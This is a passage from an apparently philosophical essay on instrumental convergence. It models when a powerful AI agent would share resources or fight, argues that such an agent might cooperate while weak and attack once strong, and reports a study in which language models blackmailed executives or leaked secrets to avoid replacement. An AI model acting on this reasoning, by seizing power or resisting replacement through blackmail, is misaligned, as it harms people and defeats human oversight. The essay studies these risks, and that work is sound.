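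- for a straightforward maximiser, 1/3 + 2*re*/3.

So it pays to be a constrained maximiser if and only if

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, two cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as a cheat is to fool one of them. If only a tenth is constrained, they must be more than eleven times as likely.

Critics object that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Once the other person has done her part, cheating her has the higher expected utility. Gauthier thinks that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts it leads to are rational too. This resembles the dispute about resolute choice, and orthodox expected utility theory supports the critics.

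The argument doesn't depend on what the two people want, but it assumes that each does better with the other's cooperation than without it. Suppose one of them could take what she wanted and get 0.9 without an agreement. Cooperation would give her only 2/3, so she would have no use for a disposition that made people willing to cooperate with her.

David Hume imagined creatures who lived among us and could reason, but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humaneness would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. Gauthier accepts a similar consequence of his own theory, which leaves out animals and people who can contribute nothing to mutual benefit.

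A defender could reply that weak people often have strong friends, and that even the strong were once children and may one day be ill or old. The strong could sensibly support a rule that protects the weak as a kind of insurance. This reply has some force for humans, but an agent that never grows old and can repair itself has less reason to want that insurance.

### Sharing or fighting

A small model shows when the choice changes. An agent and its rivals divide resources worth 1 in total. The agent can keep a secure share *s*, or start a conflict that it wins with probability *p*. If it wins, it gets everything; if it loses, it gets nothing. Fighting costs it *c* either way. If it values every unit of resources equally and cares about nothing else, it should fight if and only if

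*p* − *c* > *s*, or equivalently *p* > *s* + *c*.

If sharing gives the agent half the resources and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1, the agent should share as long as its chance of winning is below 60 per cent. Sharing is worth 0.5, while fighting is worth 0.4 at a 50 per cent chance of winning and 0.6 at 70 per cent.

The model allows the resources to be used for any purpose, but assumes that twice as much is twice as good. To relax this assumption, let *v*(*x*) be the value of having a share *x*, with *v*(0) = 0 and *v*(1) = 1. The agent should then fight if and only if *p* > *v*(*s*) + *c*, a threshold that depends heavily on the goal.

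| What the agent's goal requires | Value of half the resources | Fights if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with every unit counting equally | 0.50 | 60% |
| As much as possible, with later units counting less (*v*(*x*) = √*x*) | 0.71 | 81% |
| At least a tenth of the resources | 1 | Never |
| At least nine tenths of the resources | 0 | 10% |

As *p* approaches 1 and *c* approaches 0, every agent in the table will fight except the one that already has all it needs. This matches Tarsney's result about near-absolute power. An agent could also refuse to fight because it cared about its rivals, in which case harming them would add to *c*. The model doesn't show how many agents would refuse for this reason.

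The share must also be secure. Suppose the agent has an even chance of winning a fight, but if it shares, its rivals may strike first and leave it with nothing. If it thinks the chance of such an attack is greater than one in five, sharing is worth less than the 0.4 it expects from fighting, so it should fight. Its rivals may reason the same way, so two sides that would both rather share can each have reason to attack. Hobbes made this point about people who would be content with moderate power, and it explains why he thought peace required a government strong enough to enforce it.

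Greater power needn't lead to war. James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because both sides lose something by fighting, there is usually some division they would both prefer to war. If the agent's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it will still keep the peace for a share of at least 0.85, and its rivals would rather have 0.15 than fight and probably lose everything. But if its chance of winning is 99 per cent and it would lose only 0.01 by fighting, its rivals can keep at most 0.02. The two sides may still call this cooperation, even though the agent has nearly everything. Handing over resources may also weaken the rivals further, and they have no guarantee that the agent won't ask for more.

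The optimistic and pessimistic readings mostly describe different circumstances, which differ in how powerful the agent is as well as in what it wants. Sharadin presents the pessimist as correcting an anthropocentric bias, the assumption that machines will have goals suitably similar to ours. But a sand-counter no stronger than its neighbours could have good reason to trade with them, and a human with ordinary ambitions and irresistible power might have good reason not to trade.

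### Cooperation that can end suddenly

Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons to guarantee safe behaviour, because his pi-calculating machine would cooperate only while cooperating produced the most digits. Such cooperation could end suddenly. In the model, an agent with a threshold of 60 per cent shares when its chance of winning is 59 per cent and fights when it is 61 per cent, though its goal hasn't changed and its power has hardly grown.

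The agent's earlier conduct would give little warning of an attack, because at 59 per cent it behaves just like an agent that is fond of its neighbours. If it expects to become stronger, it also has a reason to keep the peace in the meantime, since it could lose everything by attacking too early. And if people are useful to it as well as threatening, becoming more capable could remove both reasons for sharing, because it would be better at fighting and would need less of their work.

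Bostrom's own qualifications make this less certain. He says that an agent unsure whether other powerful agents exist faces strategic considerations that we don't yet understand. Suppose our agent has a 95 per cent chance of beating its known rivals, but there is also a chance *h* that a stronger party is watching and would take everything from an aggressor. With a half share and a cost of 0.1, the agent should fight only if

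0.95 × (1 − *h*) − 0.1 > 0.5,

which means that *h* must be below about 37 per cent. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent agent might suspect it was living in a computer simulation run by another such agent. What it should do would then depend on its guesses about the simulation, since the unseen party could also reward aggression.

A more dependable remedy is Bostrom's idea that agents could make themselves value keeping promises for its own sake. If they could make this change openly, they could use it to enforce agreements with one another. An agent that did this while weak would still count breaking its word as a loss after it became strong. Such an agent resembles Gauthier's constrained maximiser, except that keeping the agreement now serves one of its goals. However, the others must ask for the change while they still have something to offer.

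### Whether instrumental goals are friendlier

John Wentworth and David Lorell take a more hopeful view of instrumental goals in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025). They describe someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if she has to go out for cocoa powder first, she will take care not to break the eggs on her way, because she still needs them. An instrumental goal therefore has implicit limits, since pursuing it carelessly could spoil other things the same final goal requires.

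In the second example, a chef bakes a cake because he wants his restaurant to succeed. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools. He also puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Every chef needs clean plates, empty counters and money. A chef who cared only about his own cake might take them all, but this one has reason to leave them available and even to clean a counter for someone else.

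Wentworth and Lorell call this happy instrumental convergence. They suggest that an agent could avoid getting in the way of most others, whatever they wanted, by protecting what almost everyone needs. They then propose building a machine with only instrumental goals and no final ones. They hope it would be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it and keep its actions open to inspection.

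The chefs' shared final goal explains most of their good behaviour. Any two people who both want the restaurant to succeed have reason to keep each other informed, whether or not we call their tasks instrumental. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such a chef might happily ruin a taxi driver in another city. The chefs' habits also don't make the kitchen a good home for cockroaches, even though cockroaches need food and shelter too.

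Online critics added that a machine which cared only about commonly useful things might fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would make the batteries and robots easy for them to use. But this works only if the machine counts those agents' plans among the ones it should protect. In the restaurant, the chef protects his colleagues' work because it serves his own final goal. Without that goal, we need another explanation of why he should care about their work. The same is true of the machine, which may otherwise have no reason to share its batteries.

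Someone in the same discussion suggested that such a machine would respect something like property rights, because some way of dividing up control might suit very different goals. But Hobbes held that property exists only where some power can compel people to keep their agreements. The restaurant is a poor model for war or policing, where one side succeeds by defeating the other's plans.

The proposal could still be useful to machine designers. If most goals require the same few things, a designer might only have to give a machine the goal of leaving those things available to others, without describing everything people value. But that goal favours other agents, so the machine's reason for leaving those things available isn't one that every agent already has.

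### Parity between the two readings

Sharadin's contrastive objection is that a claim of convergence is incomplete without a stated alternative. He uses it only against the pessimist, but it raises a similar problem for the optimists he lists.

| Act | Almost any goal favours it over | Many goals don't favour it over |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring extreme resources | Acquiring none | Acquiring moderate resources |
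| Helping a stranger | Making an enemy of her for no benefit | Leaving her alone |
| Securing a large income | Having no income | Having a moderate income |

A reason to help someone rather than make a pointless enemy of her is not reassuring, just as a reason to seek extreme resources rather than none is not frightening. If she is in trouble, the relevant choice is between helping her and walking past, and many goals give no reason to help. So anyone who thinks the contrastive objection defeats Bostrom's argument can't assume that a general reason to help survives it.

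Rawls has a better answer than Bostrom on primary goods, because he says what the parties are choosing between. His cautious party, comparing 30 units of income with 10, doesn't need to know whether 30 is better than every other amount. Kant also specifies an alternative, a world in which nobody helps anyone, but he compares worlds rather than one person's acts.

The share-or-fight model also specifies its alternatives, but it includes only two. A real agent might instead trade, move away or build something that nobody else wants. Before predicting that it will fight, or that it will share, we have to show that the predicted choice is better for it than all the others.

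### What each side still has to show

The optimist can restrict her claim to human beings, who have limited powers, many goals and long experience of depending on one another. But if she wants convergent reasons to support morality, they must be both weighty and of the right kind. An employer who pays fair wages only to prevent strikes loses that reason when he finds a way to make strikes impossible, yet if he owed his workers fair wages before, he surely still owes them now. An optimist who wants only a peaceful society may be satisfied with less, namely that people behave well and institutions stop anyone from becoming too strong.

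The pessimist needs to predict only that some capable agents will do serious harm, even if the reason isn't weighty in every case or one that a good person would act on. But she has to predict this without knowing the agents' goals. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that a superintelligent machine's final goals seem hard to predict, but some of its instrumental goals don't. The model supports this only in part. It predicts that a machine certain to win without loss will take whatever its goal still requires, but for a less powerful machine the threshold could be 10 per cent or 81 per cent, or there could be none.

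Tests of existing systems can help with only some of this. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 language models access to email at fictional companies. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Models from every developer they tested sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets when this would prevent the replacement or serve the goal. Such experiments can show that particular systems do these things and which pressures make them more likely, but not that almost all possible goals would have the same effect. Developers train these models in similar ways on similar human writing, and a goal assigned in an instruction may not be the system's final goal. The researchers also left few harmless ways to succeed, so we learn little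 about what the models would do with better alternatives. If a model behaved well, we still wouldn't know whether it would do so when it could win a conflict with everyone else, because an assistant with an email account has very little chance of winning one.
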